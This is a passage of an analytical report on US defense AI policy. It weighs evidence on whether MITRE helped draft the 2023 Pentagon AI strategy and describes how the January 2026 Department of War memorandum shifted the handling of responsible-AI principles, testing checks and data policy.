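A biography crediting a MITRE employee with writing part of the strategy would show that MITRE helped draft it, as would a record of a draft that MITRE delivered. Advising is broader, and could be anything from a study of the department's data problems to comments on a late draft. To carry out the strategy after its release, components had 60 days to name an office in charge, and the CDAO had to write fuller guidance, work out the performance measures and review progress every year. The Pentagon's FFRDC rules would allow MITRE to help with all of this under officials' supervision.

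The 2024 advertisement fits the last of these best. It lists "Strategic Road mapping" for the department as preferred experience, and a roadmap usually sets out steps toward a goal already chosen. The timing also fits, because the department had cleared the strategy for publication in June 2023 and released it that November. But MITRE does not mention the strategy in the advertisement.

The fact that the 2023 strategy doesn't mention MITRE is very weak evidence that MITRE had no part in it. Advisers' work normally goes out under the sponsor's name, and the strategy doesn't credit the CDAO's own staff individually, so it would probably look the same whether MITRE had written half of it or none. MITRE did have a general role advising the office, but so did other organizations, and an adviser on testing might never see the office's strategy, so crediting MITRE with the document on that basis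 would be a guess. MITRE's publications, congressional testimony and staff biographies are likelier to contain a credit than the policies themselves. MITRE's link to the JAIC's assurance work, for example, came from a conference biography.

### What changed in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. It was one of three coordinated memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a "wartime-speed" agenda. The Department of War (2026) ordered seven fast projects, including a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, development of AI agents for battle management, and access to commercial models for its three million personnel. It told the CDAO to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release.

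The memorandum also redefined "Responsible AI." The department must avoid models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models with usage policies that could limit lawful military uses. The CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to include standard wording that permits "any lawful use." Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth went further, saying, "Gone are the days of equitable AI."

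That is hard to reconcile with the second of the five principles. Hegseth was attacking what he called "DEI and social justice infusions," but the principle concerns unintended bias of any kind. A detector that works in the desert but fails in the forest is biased in that sense, and American troops would suffer the consequences. Testing under the "reliable" principle might catch the same fault, so the practical loss could be small if that testing continues.

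The larger change may be in the attitude to checks. Johnson and Hanna had presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because commanders, companies and allies would accept systems they had reason to trust. They hoped the Toolkit would make it possible to track its effect on missions, but their slides contain no such results. The Department of War held that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment." It listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers," and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board apparently could waive the directive's link to the principles. A 30-day deadline also leaves little time for a seven-stage assessment of each new model.

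Data policy changed less. The memorandum cites the 2021 data-sharing order that the 2023 strategy relied on, and gives military departments and other components 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data. However, it focuses on access and does not discuss the quality checks that formed the base of the 2023 pyramid.

The department's 2026 memorandum did not formally cancel the earlier policies. The 2023 strategy had expressly superseded its two predecessors, but the memorandum does not mention that strategy, the Pathway, the Toolkit or the five principles. The department instead told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line, which could mean anything from light editing to withdrawal. The Air Force was still presenting the 2023 strategy and the Pathway on its website in March 2026. This is modest evidence that the policies were still in force, since nobody may have got around to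 removing the page. In July, six months after Hegseth had dismissed one of the department's ethical principles, CDAO still had a self-assessment page online, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, which linked to both the Pathway and the Toolkit. On that page, CDAO asked offices how they ensured that their systems followed the principles.
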